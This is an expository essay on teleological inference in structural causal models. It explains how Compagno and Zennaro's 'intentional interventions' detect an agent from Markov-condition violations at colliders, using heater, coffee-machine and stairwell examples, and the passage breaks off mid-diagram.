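# Teleological inference: detecting agents and their intentions from colliders and forks in causal graphs

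## Causal graphs and the question of what an action is for

Teleological inference is reasoning from what happens in a system to the purposes of an agent who acts on it. The investigator already knows what causes what in the system, and wants to know whether an agent set some part of it on purpose and, if so, which of the results the agent intended. For example, if a heater is on only in bad weather, although nothing in the house connects it to the weather, the question is whether somebody turned it on. If smoking gives a person both pleasure and lung damage, the question is which of the two the person smokes for.

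In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) pose both puzzles using causal graphs. Statisticians and computer scientists developed these graphs to find causes rather than purposes. Answering the puzzles requires a little knowledge of the graphs and some philosophy of action from the 1950s and 1970s.

### Variables, arrows and noise

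In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. They connect variables, which are things that can take different values, such as the state of a heater or the temperature of a room. Behind the arrows stand equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a gas grill as its example, with equations such as these:

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

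Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The flame goes from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the igniter is 1 if somebody presses it. Unlike algebraic equations, these equations have a direction. Turning up the flame cooks the meat, but cooking the meat some other way doesn't light the grill. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the framework, writes that an effect "listens to" its causes, meaning only that it depends on them.

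A real grill also depends on things the diagram leaves out, such as the wind. So each variable X gets an equation of the form X = f(direct causes of X, U), where the noise term U stands for everything outside the diagram that affects X. In Compagno and Zennaro's model of the heated room, the equation for temperature is T = W + H + U. Here W is 1 in good weather, H is 1 when the heater is on, and U covers everything else, such as an open oven. Given the values of the noise terms, the equations determine all the other variables, so all the randomness in the model comes from the noise. A structural causal model consists of the variables, the equations, the noise terms and the probabilities of the noise. Compagno and Zennaro also assume that the noise terms of different variables are independent, which amounts to assuming that no hidden factor affects two variables at once.

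Any path through a larger graph consists of chains, forks and colliders. In a chain, such as gas level → flame → cooked meat, the two ends depend on each other only through the middle. Among grills whose flame is at medium, knowing the gas level does not help predict how the meat will turn out. A fork is a variable with two or more effects. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer and brings on a storm, so the barometer predicts the storm, but it tells someone who already knows the pressure nothing more about the storm.

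A collider is a variable with two or more causes. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a given value. Conditioning on a collider can make its independent causes dependent, whereas conditioning on the common cause in a fork can make its dependent effects independent. For example, if we flip two fair coins and count the heads, the graph is first coin → number of heads ← second coin. The coins are independent, so the second lands heads half the time whatever the first shows. But if we keep only the pairs with exactly one head, the second coin always shows the opposite of the first, even though neither coin affects the other.

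*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives a less artificial example. Suppose that ability and parental wealth are unrelated in the population, and that a university admits people for either one. Among its students, having rich parents is then a sign of lower ability, because students with rich parents may have been admitted for their wealth rather than their ability.

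Ambuehl and colleagues also point out that chains and forks produce the same pattern of dependence, so observation alone can't tell them apart. A collider between otherwise unconnected causes produces a different pattern, in which the causes are independent until someone conditions on the effect. If the causes are dependent in an unfiltered sample, either the graph or the account of where the data came from is wrong. The heater puzzle has this form, with the weather and the heater as the two causes of a warm room.

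### What a correlation has to answer to

The Markov condition is one of two rules that connect graphs to data. It requires that variables separated in the graph be independent in the data. Two variables are separated when every path between them is closed. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork closes a path. A collider also closes a path, unless one conditions on the collider or on anything downstream of it. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the Markov condition holds for any model without loops whose noise terms are independent. Sampling error aside, data that violate the condition therefore show that some assumption about the system is false.

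Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that variables connected in the graph are dependent in the data. It is harder to justify because causal effects can cancel. If X raises Z directly and lowers Z by exactly the same amount through a third variable, X and Z will look independent even though X causes Z along both paths. In linear models, such perfect cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the arrows are random. This is reassuring for natural systems, but less so for a system that somebody has tuned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a working preference for simpler explanations, which seems about right.

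The idea that a correlation calls for a causal explanation is older than causal graphs. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, argued for it in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes the book: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." For example, when both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, we suspect a blown fuse before we suspect that both bulbs failed.

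The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states the principle more carefully. If A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, then A causes B, B causes A, or a common cause accounts for the correlation. In the last case, A and B are independent once the value of the common cause is known. Reichenbach's example is a theatre troupe whose two leads eat together. With the encyclopedia's numbers, the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each lead falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.1 if it is not. Each lead is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but the model gives 7.3%, and the shared food accounts for all of the excess.

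The principle has exceptions, most famously entangled particles. Variables that overlap in content can also violate it. For example, if X, Y and Z are unrelated, X + Y still correlates with Y + Z. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes its chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it succeeds, so the chemical and the pollutant remain correlated even given their common cause, the start of the process. Clark Glymour replied that nobody has ever found such a factory. These exceptions matter little for heaters and cigarettes, but selection is a more serious problem. Among the admitted students, wealth and ability correlate because of who got into the sample, although neither causes the other and they share no cause.

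### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions* (2023) illustrates the difference between observing a value and imposing it with the example of smokers, who tend to have yellow teeth. Forcing somebody to smoke will change their teeth, but whitening their teeth will not change how much they smoke. Pearl writes the imposed value as do(X = x). In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation alone. In the graph, it means deleting the arrows into X. If the grill has the gas on full, the igniter pressed and the meat well done, then after do(Flame = 1) the meat comes out rare and the gas stays on full.

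The probability of an outcome can differ widely depending on whether an action is merely observed or set by intervention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman named Cheryl occasionally has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel, and it makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. The chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and 12% on other days. If she decides by intervention whether to eat one, the chance is 26% either way, because eating bananas does not cause her migraines.

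An intervention supports this kind of conclusion only if it is independent of the other causes at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks at the air pressure and then freely sets a barometer's needle to match. The needle still predicts storms, although it has no effect on them. For a causal researcher, the experiment is flawed because the needle's position still depends on the air pressure. Teleological inference uses that dependence to learn about the experimenter, whose interventions respond to the state of the system in a way that can be detected in the data.

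Questions about purpose require one more operation, because they concern what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that the weather is bad (W = 0), the heater is on (H = 1) and the temperature reads 1.1 on the model's scale. To find how warm the room would have been with the heater off, we first infer the noise from the observed values. Since 1.1 = 0 + 1 + U, U is 0.1. We then keep that noise, set H to 0 and solve again, which gives a temperature of 0.1, a cold room. We must infer the noise before changing H because the observations come from the world without the intervention.

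Alexander Balke and Pearl represented this procedure as a twin graph. It shows the system beside a copy that shares its noise variables, and the change applies only to the copy.

Without the equations and the noise, a graph and a table of frequencies usually give only a range for a counterfactual probability. Suppose 11% of people exposed to asbestos get lung cancer, compared with 6% of unexposed people. Ted was exposed and has cancer. The probability that he would have escaped it without the exposure is between 45% and 100%, because the same two percentages fit very different mixtures of people whom asbestos harms, people who would have fallen ill anyway, and people whom it protects.

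### Two senses of "why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In the passage O'Brien quotes in *Actions and questions*, this is the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a "Why?" question about something the speaker did, but it doesn't give a reason for doing it. Anscombe admits that it is hard to specify the right sense without already relying on the idea of a reason for acting.

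Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, builds on her distinction and sorts the questions into causal ones, which ask what brought an event about, and final ones, which ask what end somebody had in view. On Anscombe's view the answer to a final question does not name a further event in the agent's head. As Richter, in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, summarises her, the intention is an aspect of the act rather than something that comes before the act and causes it. (Donald Davidson held, against her, that intentions are causes.)

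She also illustrates the difference between an agent and an observer with an example that Thompson (1998) retells in *Intention*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what goes into the basket. If the list and basket disagree, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper corrects the basket. Compagno draws the same distinction between seeing, which means fitting a value to the world, and doing, which means making the world fit the value.

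Georg Henrik von Wright, writing in the early 1970s, connected action to causal systems. He held that to act is to interfere with the course of the world, making something true that would not otherwise have come true. Someone who reports a murder, for example, states that a man is dead because of somebody and implies that he would otherwise be alive. Von Wright called this implied comparison the counterfactual element in action. He also tried to define causation through action. On his definition, roughly, p causes q if we could bring about q by doing p, or prevent q by suppressing p. Critics objected that this is circular, since doing something is already causing something, and that it has trouble with causes nobody can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates. Pearl's do-operator avoids the second difficulty because it doesn't refer to people. Teleological inference starts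 from a given causal model, so it needs only von Wright's account of action and not his definition of causation.

Compagno joins the two traditions in a pair of counterfactuals:

- If not A, then not B.
- If not want(B), then not do(A).

The upper counterfactual makes A a cause of B. In Compagno's example, A is eating well and B is good health, so a person who ate badly would lose their health. The lower counterfactual makes B an intended effect of A, so a person who did not care about their health would not bother to eat well. Both use the same A and B, and the graph has no extra variable called "intention". Evidence for the lower counterfactual depends on the upper one being true. A man who performs magic rites for his health certainly intends something, but Compagno argues that his intention leaves no trace in the world because the rites do nothing.

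The lower counterfactual can't be tested directly, because nobody can switch off a want. To test the hypothesis that people light fires for warmth, Compagno proposes watching whether they light them in summer, when they are already warm. Summer changes whether they need the fire, but not whether they want to be warm. Anscombe had seen that one can contradict an intention of doing P for the sake of Q by telling the agent either that Q won't happen even if he does P, or that Q will happen anyway. An experimenter could arrange either situation. To infer the want from the result, one has to assume that a person who stops when the action no longer makes a difference to Q would also stop if he no longer cared about Q. That assumption is easy to accept in the fire example. A definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which Compagno cites as a variant of his own, is closer to what such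 a test measures: an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to it.

### All the effects arrive together

Someone who puts a coin into a coffee machine gets an espresso, loses the coin, and causes the machine to use some water and electricity. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, uses this example to introduce what he calls the "fundamental problem" of teleological inference: an action has many effects that occur together, and only some of them are intended. A perfect causal model of the machine would include every effect of the coin without indicating that the coffee was the intended one. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since each new customer also gets the coffee and loses the coin.

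Foreseeing an effect does not make it the purpose of an action either. Smokers know that smoking harms their lungs, and customers know that coffee costs money. Coffee is the purpose of the purchase because customers would stop buying if the machine stopped making it, but would keep buying if the machine stopped wasting water. In Pearl's phrase, an event listens to all of its causes, whereas an action listens to only some of its effects.

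That last clause sounds like backward causation, as if the coffee caused the coin to be inserted earlier. Compagno answers by distinguishing a variable from an intervention on it. The hot stove causes the water to boil, not the other way around. But *turning on* the stove is an intervention from outside the system, and whether somebody does it can depend on what they expect the water to do. If someone takes the pot away, the stove stays off, even though the graph has no arrow from water to stove.

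Adding the intention to the graph as another variable would create a loop again, because the temperature would affect the intention, the intention would set the heater, and the heater would change the temperature. Compagno and Zennaro avoid this by having the agent respond to the temperature the room would have had if the agent had done nothing, rather than the temperature that results from the action. The agent can estimate that temperature beforehand by looking out of the window or reading a thermometer. It belongs to a different copy of the system, so a twin graph can hold both temperatures. The extra arrow runs from the room temperature in the copy without the action to the heater in the copy with it, and no arrow runs back. Compagno and Zennaro call the result a structural final model, and in it the data come from the copy in which the agent has acted.

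## A heater that is on only in bad weather: detecting an agent from a collider

In Compagno and Zennaro's first example, the weather (W) and a heater (H) both affect the temperature (T) of a room. The graph is the collider W → T ← H, so the weather and the heater should be independent. But an investigator who records all three over many days finds that the heater is often on in bad weather and never in good weather.

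The investigator could decide that the graph is wrong and add an arrow from the weather to the heater. Compagno and Zennaro focus on the other possibility, that the graph correctly shows how the room works by itself and somebody has been setting the heater.

A person who wants to avoid a cold room can leave the heater off in good weather, when the room is warm anyway, but has to turn it on in bad weather. The person doesn't need to care about the weather or even look at it, because a thermometer is enough. But the temperature depends on the weather, so anybody who acts on the temperature will use the heater in a way that correlates with the weather, unlike somebody who flips a coin to decide.

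Compagno's *A Counterfactual View of Intention* calls this "controlling for a collider", using the statistical term for conditioning on a variable. The comparison partly holds. An investigator who kept only the days when the room was warm, and discarded the cold and hot ones, would also find the heater on in bad weather and off in good weather. But the investigator produces this dependence by discarding days, whereas the person in the room produces it by changing the heater, so it appears in the complete record.

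### Two copies of one room

*Final models* (Compagno, 2023) made an early attempt to draw this person's behaviour in a single graph by reversing one arrow. The graph became W → T → do(H), where do(H) marks the heater as something an agent sets. This chain correctly predicts that the heater depends on the weather. But the reversed arrow replaces the one that represented the heater warming the room, which is the reason for turning it on. Compagno has to add in words that the causation still runs the usual way ("Cooked noodles do not turn the stove on"). Putting both arrows in the graph would create a loop.

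The structural final model (SFM) avoids the loop by separating the actual temperature from the temperature there would have been without the agent. An SFM is produced by an intentional intervention, which consists of a variable X that the agent sets, a variable Y that X affects, and a rule f that gives a value of X for every value of Y. Compagno and Zennaro write it as do*(X* = f(y)), where y is the value Y would have had if the agent had done nothing. In the heater example, X is the heater, Y is the temperature, and the rule is to turn the heater on if the temperature would otherwise be below 0.5, on a scale where 0 is cold, 1 is warm and 2 is hot.

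The construction goes as follows.

1. Start from the agentless model. Its equations are W = noise of W, H = noise of H, and T = W + H + noise of T. The second equation means that the heater goes on and off for reasons outside the diagram, such as a faulty switch.
2. Copy the variables and the equations, and mark the copies with a star: W*, H* and T*. Do not copy the noise. Each starred variable takes the same noise term as its original, so both copies of the room have the same weather.
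3. In the copy, delete the heater's equation and put H* = f(T) in its place. The T here has no star.
4. Leave the other equations in the copy alone. In particular T* = W* + H* + noise of T, so the heater still warms the room.

The second step produces an ordinary twin graph in the same way as *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021). The third step, which adds an arrow from one copy to the other, is new.

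Compagno and Zennaro's formal definition also conditions the noise on Y = y. For a single day, this is the inference that any counterfactual requires. If the room would have been at 0 without the agent, the weather must have been bad and the heater off. Over many days y varies, and the noise across all of them keeps its original distribution, so a simulation can draw the noise at random, compute T from it and feed T to the rule.

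The investigator observes only the starred variables and has to imagine the others, whereas in an ordinary counterfactual the investigator has to imagine the altered copy. Compagno and Zennaro prove that ordinary counterfactuals and interventions are limiting cases of their operator. For example, an experimenter who sets the heater to 1 every day, whatever the temperature, is an agent who follows a constant rule and responds to nothing in the model.

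An easy way to avoid the loop is to put times on the variables, so that the temperature at six affects the heater at seven, which affects the temperature at eight. Statisticians already model decisions this way, for instance when a doctor adjusts a dose after each test result, and they call the resulting policy a dynamic treatment. Compagno and Zennaro show that a dynamic treatment with two time steps and no arrows between the steps amounts to an intentional intervention, except that the noise may change from one step to the next. They leave time out because data often don't include it. A table with one row per day, for example, does not record whether the cold or the heater came first. The timed graph also handles one case badly. Somebody who turns the heater on an hour before a cold night is responding to a cold room that never occurs, so no earlier temperature reading could stand in for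 T.

### What the agent has to know, and how fast it has to act

The construction rests on two assumptions. The first, "perfect knowledge", is that the agent knows the true causal graph, so its rule for using the heater serves its goal. An agent that wrongly believed the heater cools the room might turn it on whenever the room would otherwise be hot, and the heater would be on only in good weather. The investigator would still find a dependence and be right to suspect an agent, but would probably conclude that the agent likes the heat. So the assumption matters more for inferring an agent's intentions than for detecting the agent.

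Compagno and Zennaro also rely on the assumption that the agent knows the graph to exclude agents who misjudge how cold the room would be. Strictly speaking, knowing the graph is not enough for that. The graph shows that weather affects temperature, but not by how much, and it doesn't show today's weather. The rule f(T) takes as input the exact temperature the room would have without the agent, so the agent also needs the equations and some evidence about the noise.

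The test still works when the agent makes a fair number of mistakes. With the probabilities that Compagno and Zennaro use in their simulation, a perfectly informed agent produces a correlation of about −0.58 between weather and heater. If the agent breaks the rule on a random tenth of days, the correlation is still about −0.44. It vanishes only when the agent is wrong half the time, which amounts to choosing at random.

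The second assumption is that the agent acts much faster than outside conditions change, which justifies giving both copies the same noise. If the agent sees that the room is going to be cold and turns the heater on within a minute, the weather in the copy where they act is the weather they were responding to. If they took a week, the weather would have changed. Suppose that on half of all days the weather is redrawn at random between the agent's judgement and action. The correlation between the heater and the weather at the time of acting then falls by half, to about −0.29. If the weather is always redrawn before the agent acts, the correlation is zero, even though the agent follows the same rule.

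Compagno and Zennaro treat the weather only as evidence about the temperature, so they don't draw an arrow from the weather into H*, even though people do look out of the window before they touch the heater. Somebody who expects to be cold will turn the heater on even if the sun is shining, and somebody whose oven has been on all afternoon will leave the heater off in the rain. On this view, the action depends only on its goal, and everything else affects the action through the estimate of what would happen to the goal if the agent did nothing.

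### From the heater back to the weather

In the agentless graph, the only path between weather and heater runs through the temperature, where the two arrows collide, so the path is closed. The SFM contains a second path between the variables that the investigator observes:

H* ← T ← W ← noise of W → W*

The path between the observed heater and the observed weather has no collider, so it is open as long as the investigator doesn't condition on any of the variables in the middle. The same noise makes the weather bad in both copies. Bad weather in the agentless copy lowers T, and a low T makes the agent turn on the heater. The dependence between the heater and the weather in the data therefore no longer violates the Markov condition.

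The path detours through the noise because the graph has two nodes for the same weather. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, prove that two nodes in such a graph are the same variable if they have the same equation, the same noise, and parents with the same values. The heater has no effect on the weather, so W* and W always have the same value, and merging them shortens the path to W → T → H*. This is the chain from Compagno's 2023 graph, except that the heater now acts on a separate node, T*.

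Shpitser and Pearl also warn that duplicate nodes can mislead anyone who reads dependence off the graph. In the heater's SFM, T does not depend on W among days with the same W*, even though an arrow joins W to T, because W* already fixes W. An open path in a twin graph shows only that dependence is possible, and it takes more work to show that the dependence exists.

Compagno and Zennaro prove as their first proposition that an SFM never contains a loop. The proof is short. The agentless graph has no loops by assumption, and neither does the copy, which has the same arrows apart from those into the variable that the agent sets. The only arrow between the copies runs from T to H*, out of the agentless copy and into the other. A path that crosses over has no way back, so it can never return to its starting point. (The shared noise terms don't help, because no arrows point into them.)

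The paper's appendix mistakenly lists H* and W* as separated in the final graph. This contradicts Compagno and Zennaro's proof, which is correct and uses an open path between the two variables. Separating them would also defeat the purpose of the SFM, because their dependence in the data would then violate the Markov condition, just as it does in the original graph. The mistaken line matches an entry in the list for the agentless graph, so it may be a copying error.

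### Ten thousand simulated days

Compagno and Zennaro model the weather (W) and the heater (H) as separate fair coin flips. The temperature is W + H plus noise with a standard deviation of one ten-billionth, added only so that the statistical tests will run. They draw 10,000 samples and apply a Fisher z-test, which rescales the correlation between two variables and checks whether it is too far from zero to be chance. At the conventional 0.05 threshold they use, the test wrongly reports a correlation between independent variables about one time in twenty.

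Without an agent, the test results match the graph. The tests find that weather and heater are independent but become dependent once the temperature is known, and that heater and temperature are dependent. Compagno and Zennaro then replace the heater's equation with the agent's rule, H* = 1 if T is below 0.5 and H* = 0 otherwise. With this rule, the test finds weather and heater dependent.

The size of the effect follows from the rule. Ignoring the tiny noise, there are four kinds of day, all equally likely:

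| Weather | Heater without agent (H) | Temperature without agent (T) | Observed heater (H*) | Observed temperature (T*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (0) | Off (0) | 0 | On (1) | 1 |
| Bad (0) | On (1) | 1 | Off (0) | 0 |
| Good (1) | Off (0) | 1 | Off (0) | 1 |
| Good (1) | On (1) | 2 | Off (0) | 1 |

The heater is on half the time in bad weather and never in good weather, which is a quarter of the time overall. Since W and H* are never both 1, their covariance is 0 − ½ × ¼ = −⅛. Dividing this by the product of their standard deviations, ½ and √3/4, gives a correlation of −1/√3, or about −0.58.

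With 10,000 samples, the Fisher test flags any correlation stronger than about 0.02, so it was bound to flag this one. A month of daily readings would normally be enough to detect it. The simulation is best read as a worked example, which confirms that the method works as intended for one agent, one rule and a graph known to be true because the experimenters wrote it.

The second row of the table is odd because the agent makes the room cold. The weather is bad, so the heater would have come on by itself and warmed the room, but the agent sees no need for heating and sets the heater to off. This happens because an intentional intervention replaces the heater's equation every day, including days when a sensible person would leave the heater alone. The simulated agent therefore eliminates the hot days, but a quarter of days are still cold, the same as without the agent.

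Compagno and Zennaro do not require an agent to be rational or its rule to be optimal, so their formalism allows this behaviour, but it is strange for someone who wants to be warm. Such a person would more sensibly turn the heater on when the room would otherwise be cold, and leave it as it is the rest of the time. The heater would then be on every day in bad weather and half the time in good weather, and the room would never be cold. No rule of the form f(T) can describe this person's behaviour, because a temperature of 1 could mean bad weather with the heater on, which the person should leave on, or good weather with the heater off, which the person should leave off. The rule would have to depend on H as well as T, and Compagno and Zennaro leave rules with several arguments to future work. This limitation does not affect detection here, because the correlation for the sensible agent is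 also −0.58.

The strength of the correlation depends on what the heater would do without an agent. If q is the probability that it would be on, Compagno and Zennaro's rule gives a correlation of −√((1 − q)/(1 + q)). Most real heaters stay off until somebody turns them on, so q is 0, the correlation is −1, and the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad. If the heater would be on nine days in ten without an agent, the room would seldom be cold, so the agent would seldom turn the heater on and the correlation would weaken to −0.23.

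### What Proposition 2 establishes

Compagno and Zennaro generalise from the heater in their second proposition. They hold that if an agent intervenes on one of the causes of a simple collider, the intervention will show up in the data as a violation of the Markov condition.

The proof considers any collider X → Y ← Z in which an agent sets X in response to Y. The investigator has the agentless graph and a dataset in which X and Z are dependent. The graph separates X from Z, so this dependence violates the Markov condition. In the SFM, the path X* ← Y ← Z ← noise of Z → Z* connects the observed variables X* and Z*, so their dependence no longer violates the condition.

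Every step of this is right, but the proof assumes the dependence between X and Z from the start, as part of the description of the data. It shows that if there is a violation, an SFM can account for it. The proposition needs the converse, that if there is an agent, there will be a violation. In their discussion, Compagno and Zennaro assert that such an intervention "inevitably produces violations of Markovianity", but they then list exceptions, such as an agent who acts at random.

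An agent can respond to the temperature every day and still produce no violation. Suppose that, in the same room with the same two fair coins, the agent turns the heater on when the room would be cold *or* hot, and off when it would be warm. In bad weather the room would be cold half the time, and in good weather it would be hot half the time, so the heater is on half the time in either weather. The weather and the heater are therefore independent, even though the path in the SFM is open and the agent's rule uses the temperature.

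This is a failure of faithfulness, and like most such failures it depends on exact probabilities. If the heater would be on 60% of the time without the agent, rather than 50%, the agent has it on 40% of the time in bad weather and 60% in good weather, and a large enough sample will show the difference. It is also hard to imagine what goal such an agent would have. But the definition of an intentional intervention allows any rule, so the proposition is false as stated.

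A narrower version is true, and it covers the kind of agent one would expect to control a heater. Suppose the agent turns the heater on whenever the room would otherwise be colder than some threshold c. Good weather adds 1 to the temperature, so the heater is on in bad weather if H plus the noise of T is below c, and in good weather only if the same sum is below c − 1. The two probabilities differ by the chance that the sum falls between c − 1 and c, which is the chance that the weather decides whether the room would be colder than the threshold. In the simulation this chance is one half. So with such an agent, weather and heater are always dependent, unless the weather never changes whether the room would be colder than the threshold.

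A dependence between two causes is symmetric, so it does not by itself reveal which of them the agent sets. With the heater the answer is obvious, because nobody can set the weather. In less obvious cases, it helps to know how each cause behaves without an agent. In the simulation, the share of days with the heater on drops from a half to a quarter when an agent is present, while the share of days with good weather stays at a half. Having more causes also helps. Compagno and Zennaro note that their proof extends to colliders with any number of causes, with the violation appearing between the cause that the agent sets and the others. If sunshine, an oven and a heater all warm a room and somebody controls the heater, the sunshine and the oven remain independent of each other, but the heater will generally depend on both, which identifies it as the cause that the agent sets.

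Compagno and Zennaro suggest that algorithms built on this test might be "sound, although incomplete", meaning that a violation is enough to flag an agent, but the absence of one does not rule an agent out. They are clearly right about incompleteness, but the claim of soundness goes further than anything in Compagno's earlier work. In *Final models*, and again in 2024, he held that teleological analysis could discover the ends of an action but could not establish that something was an action. The analyst had to decide beforehand to treat a piece of behaviour as something done rather than something that merely happened. With the collider test, investigators can for the first time use data to help make that decision, but only if they are sure enough of the agentless graph to rule out, for example, a wire from a weather sensor to the heater.

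## Other explanations of the same heater data, and agents that leave no trace

Compagno and Zennaro introduce the heater with four records. On three days the weather is bad and the heater is on, on one day the weather is good and the heater is off, and the room is warm on all four. Four days prove little, because two fair coins land on opposite sides four times running one time in sixteen. If the pattern lasted a year, nobody would put it down to chance, but at least four explanations would still fit it exactly:

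- Somebody turns the heater on whenever the room would otherwise be cold.
- A wire runs from a weather sensor on the roof to the heater.
- The weather is bad all winter and good all summer, and a timer runs the heater in winter. The season is then a hidden common cause of the weather and the heater.
- The heater goes on and off at random, but the records come from a survey that kept only the days when the room was comfortable.

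The survey conditions on a collider. If weather and heater are separate fair coin flips, the correlation between them on the warm days is −1. A survey that drops only the cold days still leaves a correlation of −0.5, close to the −0.58 that the agent produces in the simulation.

Compagno and Zennaro describe agent detection as a verification problem, in which the investigator proposes an agent and checks whether it accounts for the data. The person at the heater accounts for the data, but so do the roof sensor, the timer and the survey. Compagno and Zennaro exclude the sensor by assuming that the causal graph is correct, and the timer by assuming that the noise terms are independent. They don't discuss selection, so excluding the survey requires a third assumption, that the records are complete. The table of weather, heater and temperature is the same in every case, so an investigator has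 to justify all three assumptions with something else.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

Nobody can set the weather over a town, but a caravan would fit into a climate chamber, where an experimenter could choose the weather each day by tossing a coin. The coin makes the weather independent of the season. The experimenter could also warm the room from another source, such as an oven that adds 1 to the temperature, or track down the records that a survey threw away. The four explanations predict different results:

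| Explanation | Weather set by coin toss | Oven on in bad weather | Discarded records added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who responds to the temperature | Heater on in bad weather only | Heater off, room warm | None to add |
| Roof sensor | Heater on in bad weather only | Heater on, room hot | None to add |
| Seasonal timer | Heater on all winter, whatever the weather | Heater on, room hot | None to add |
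| Survey of comfortable days | No correlation in the full records | Heater on half the time in the full records | Correlation disappears |

Of these experiments, only the oven distinguishes the person from the roof sensor. When the oven has already warmed the room, the person has no reason to turn on the heater, whereas the sensor still switches it on in bad weather. The timer can sometimes be tested without an intervention, since a rainy week in July has the same effect as artificial bad weather.

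The oven can mislead an investigator who still looks only at comfortable days. With the oven on, the room is comfortable only if the weather is bad and the heater is off. The heater would therefore always be off on those days, just as if somebody were watching the temperature. The weather would also always be bad, which should make the investigator suspicious.

A person can also fail the oven test. A caretaker told to run the heater whenever it rains would leave it on in a hot room, so the test couldn't distinguish the caretaker from the roof sensor. The test shows whether the heater depends on the temperature, which is evidence about what the agent responds to, if there is an agent.

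### Agents that the collider test misses

An agent who sets the heater at random leaves the weather and the heater independent. Compagno and Zennaro consider an agent who does this to hide, and they point out that the heater might then be on more or less often than usual. If a faulty switch has the heater on half the time and the agent has it on 80% of the time, the change could reveal the agent. But the causal graph doesn't show how often the heater would be on without an agent, so the investigator would have to learn that separately. A worsening fault in the switch could produce the same change, and an agent who tosses a fair coin would produce no change.

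People also randomise for reasons other than hiding. Compagno notes in *A Counterfactual View of Intention* that scientists assign values at random to uncover causal relations. The collider test therefore misses randomised experiments, which are among the most deliberate interventions.

No statistical test can detect an agent who gives the heater exactly the value it would have had anyway, because each day's record is the same with or without the agent. Compagno and Zennaro connect this case with a puzzle in Wittgenstein and Anscombe about the difference between an arm that drops and an arm that somebody lowers at the same speed. Their formalism allows such an agent because they count every variable among its own effects, so the agent can respond to the heater itself by leaving its value as it is.

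An agent who holds a variable constant can be just as invisible. If a heater never comes on in summer anyway, somebody who decides to keep it off all summer leaves no trace. Missing these agents does little harm as long as conditions stay the same, because they make no difference to what happens. It matters more if the investigator wants to predict what would happen after a change, such as a fault that starts turning the heater on in July.

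The collider test also requires the agent's goal to have another cause. Suppose somebody lights a lamp to see in a windowless cellar. Nothing else brightens the cellar, so the lamp's use can't correlate with another source of light. In a room with a window, the same person would use the lamp mostly after dark, and the correlation between lamp and daylight would reveal the agent. The records must also include the other cause. If the weather never changed, an agent might still turn the heater on whenever the oven was off, but a table that left out the oven would show nothing unusual.

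Sometimes a dependence doesn't show up in any pair of variables. Imagine a stairwell light that has three switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. The people on the two lower floors leave their switches, W and V, up or down at random. Someone on the top floor wants the stairs dark. The top switch stays down unless this person moves it, and they put it up whenever the light would otherwise be on, which is when exactly one of the lower switches is up. The top switch's position is then H* = W xor V, where "xor" means that one or the other is up but not both.

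The top switch is up when exactly one of V and W is up, and down otherwise. V is up half the time whether W is up or down, so the top switch is also up half the time in either case. It is therefore independent of W and, by the same reasoning, of V, even though V and W together determine it.

This agent does violate the Markov condition, which requires the top switch to be independent of the two lower ones taken together, but testing the switches two at a time won't reveal this. The Fisher z-test that Compagno and Zennaro use won't reveal it either, even if it takes V into account, because it measures only linear correlation and every correlation here is zero. The investigator has to split the records, for example by looking only at nights when V is up. On those nights, the top switch is always in the opposite position to W.

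As with the agent who heats a room that would be either cold or hot, this agent stays hidden only if the probabilities are exact. If V were up 60% of the time, the correlation between the top switch and W would be −0.2, which a few hundred nights of data would normally be enough to detect. But this agent has an ordinary goal, so a pairwise test can miss ordinary rules as well as strange ones.

### Agents and thermostats

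A household thermostat measures the room's temperature and turns the heater on when the room gets cold. The heater is therefore on in bad weather, including artificial bad weather, and off beside a hot oven. In all three experiments, a thermostat gives the same result as a person.

Whether this makes the thermostat a false alarm depends on what an agent is. Compagno and Zennaro require an agent to be aware of the state of the system and to aim at some state of it. A thermostat can meet both requirements, because they describe awareness in terms of sensors and aiming as making some outcome as probable as possible. They also suggest using agent detection to find out whether a large language model is interacting with tools, so they don't reserve agency for people.

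Compagno was more cautious in 2024, writing that researchers should talk of intentions only where nothing simpler explains the behaviour. He gave the thermostat as a case where final models could mislead them. He calls such explanations "quasi-causal" and credits the term to von Wright, but von Wright called them "quasi-teleological", meaning that they are worded in terms of purpose but their truth depends only on a causal mechanism. Von Wright used "quasi-causal" for the opposite case, such as saying that an assassination caused a war, where the connection depends on people's reasons.

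There is an older tradition of defining purposive behaviour by its causal pattern, whether or not anybody intends anything. One influential definition comes from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), which Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, quotes in full. Sommerhoff called the pattern "directive correlation". In it, a disturbance affects both a response and the surrounding conditions, and these jointly produce the goal. In the language of causal graphs, this is a fork that feeds a collider:

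response ← disturbance → conditions

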